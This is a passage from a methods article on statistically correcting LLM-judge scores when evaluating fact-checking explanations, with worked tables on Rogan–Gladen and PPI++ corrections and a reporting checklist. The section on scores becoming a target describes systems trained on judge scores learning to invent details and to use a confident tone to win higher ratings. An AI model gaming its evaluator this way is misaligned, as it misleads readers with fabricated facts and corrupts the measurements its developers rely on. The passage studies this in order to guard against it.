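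Unlike correcting by the average gap, the Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the human-rated sample has a different share of good explanations from the test set, provided that the judge's two error rates are the same in both. A team therefore shouldn't use its known-answer tests as the human-rated sample for the average-gap correction, because they contain far more bad explanations than ordinary output does. It also shouldn't have people rate only the explanations with suspicious scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the choice of what people rate doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

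Lee and colleagues also extend their formula to rating scales. For scores from 1 to 5, the formula requires the probability of each judge score given each human score, or 25 probabilities. In a simulation with six categories and 200 labelled items, the correction removed most of the judge's tendency to avoid extreme scores. Finding enough examples of each score would be hard for fact-checking explanations, since fluent explanations rarely get a 1 or 2 for readability.

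### Does each system need its own correction?

Each system needs its own human-rated sample, because a judge can score one system more generously than another. Subtracting the same amount from every system's average leaves the differences between systems unchanged. For example, subtracting 0.72 points from the informativeness averages of both L-Defense (ChatGPT) and CofCED would correct L-Defense's average, but would leave its lead over CofCED at 1.63 points, about twice the lead in the volunteers' ratings.

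*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a correction can even make a comparison worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged each response right or wrong. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

| Subject | True lead | Judge's raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen correction | Separate PPI++ corrections |
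|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Biology | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Gemma did better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction placed it far behind and made that result look reliable. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so a single correction can't fit both. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the error. Separate corrections restored the right order but overstated Gemma's lead.

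Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking how much it differs between them. This check is useful but can miss problems. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put the wrong model clearly ahead.

Similarly, Arawjo found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. One plausible reason is that such a judge has little random error, so even a slight preference for one system looks significant. The paper therefore provides corrected versions of nine common tests, but its software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

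Newer judges still need such corrections. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in people's tastes, but a correction has to allow for those too.

### When the score becomes a target

Besides evaluating explanations, developers can use the judge's scores to pick the best of several explanations or as a reward when training a system. Both of these uses favour explanations that the judge overrates.

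Suppose a system writes four explanations of a claim and publishes the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the published explanation's score will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations above the system's mean. Its real quality will on average be only r × 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between score and quality for explanations of the same claim. In Landesberg's experiment with chatbot answers, r was 0.27. At that value, the real gain is 0.28 standard deviations, so nearly three quarters of the apparent gain is not real. With 16 explanations, the apparent gain rises to 1.77 and the real gain to only 0.48.

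Scoring the winner again removes the inflation in its score that comes from random error, but not inflation from a consistent preference of the judge's, such as for a confident tone.

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the system writes. A system rewarded on the four L-Defense criteria could learn to invent details such as the denial by the Court's press office. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, so this could happen without any intention to deceive.

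The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, errors became harder to catch after preference training, and in the study by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive tone raised chatbots' rankings. Neither experiment trained a fact-checking system on the four criteria, so the size of the effect in such a system is unknown.

A correction estimated before training won't fix the problem, because it is based on the judge's bias on the old explanations. If training raises the judge's average from 4.2 to 4.7 while people's average stays at 3.4, the gap grows from 0.8 to 1.3, and the old correction would show a half-point improvement that doesn't exist. Developers therefore need new human ratings of the trained system's explanations, preferably collected at several points during training. They should also report scores from a judge that wasn't used in training, ideally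 one from a different company.

### What should a paper report?

The G-Defense paper gives the exact version of its default language model (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) but not the judge's full prompt. A paper that relies on a judge should include:

- the judge's exact version and the date of the evaluation
- the full prompt for each criterion, and whether one call covers several criteria
- everything the judge saw besides the explanation, especially the gold label and the evidence
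- the temperature, the number of runs, how the program extracted the scores, and what happened to invalid replies
- the number of human-rated explanations and raters, how well the raters agreed with one another, and how well the judge agreed with them on single explanations and on systems
- 95% intervals for the differences between systems, and which sources of variation they cover
- whether the averages are raw or corrected, and whether each system had its own human-rated sample
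- whether the judge, or a related model, helped to write, select or train the explanations
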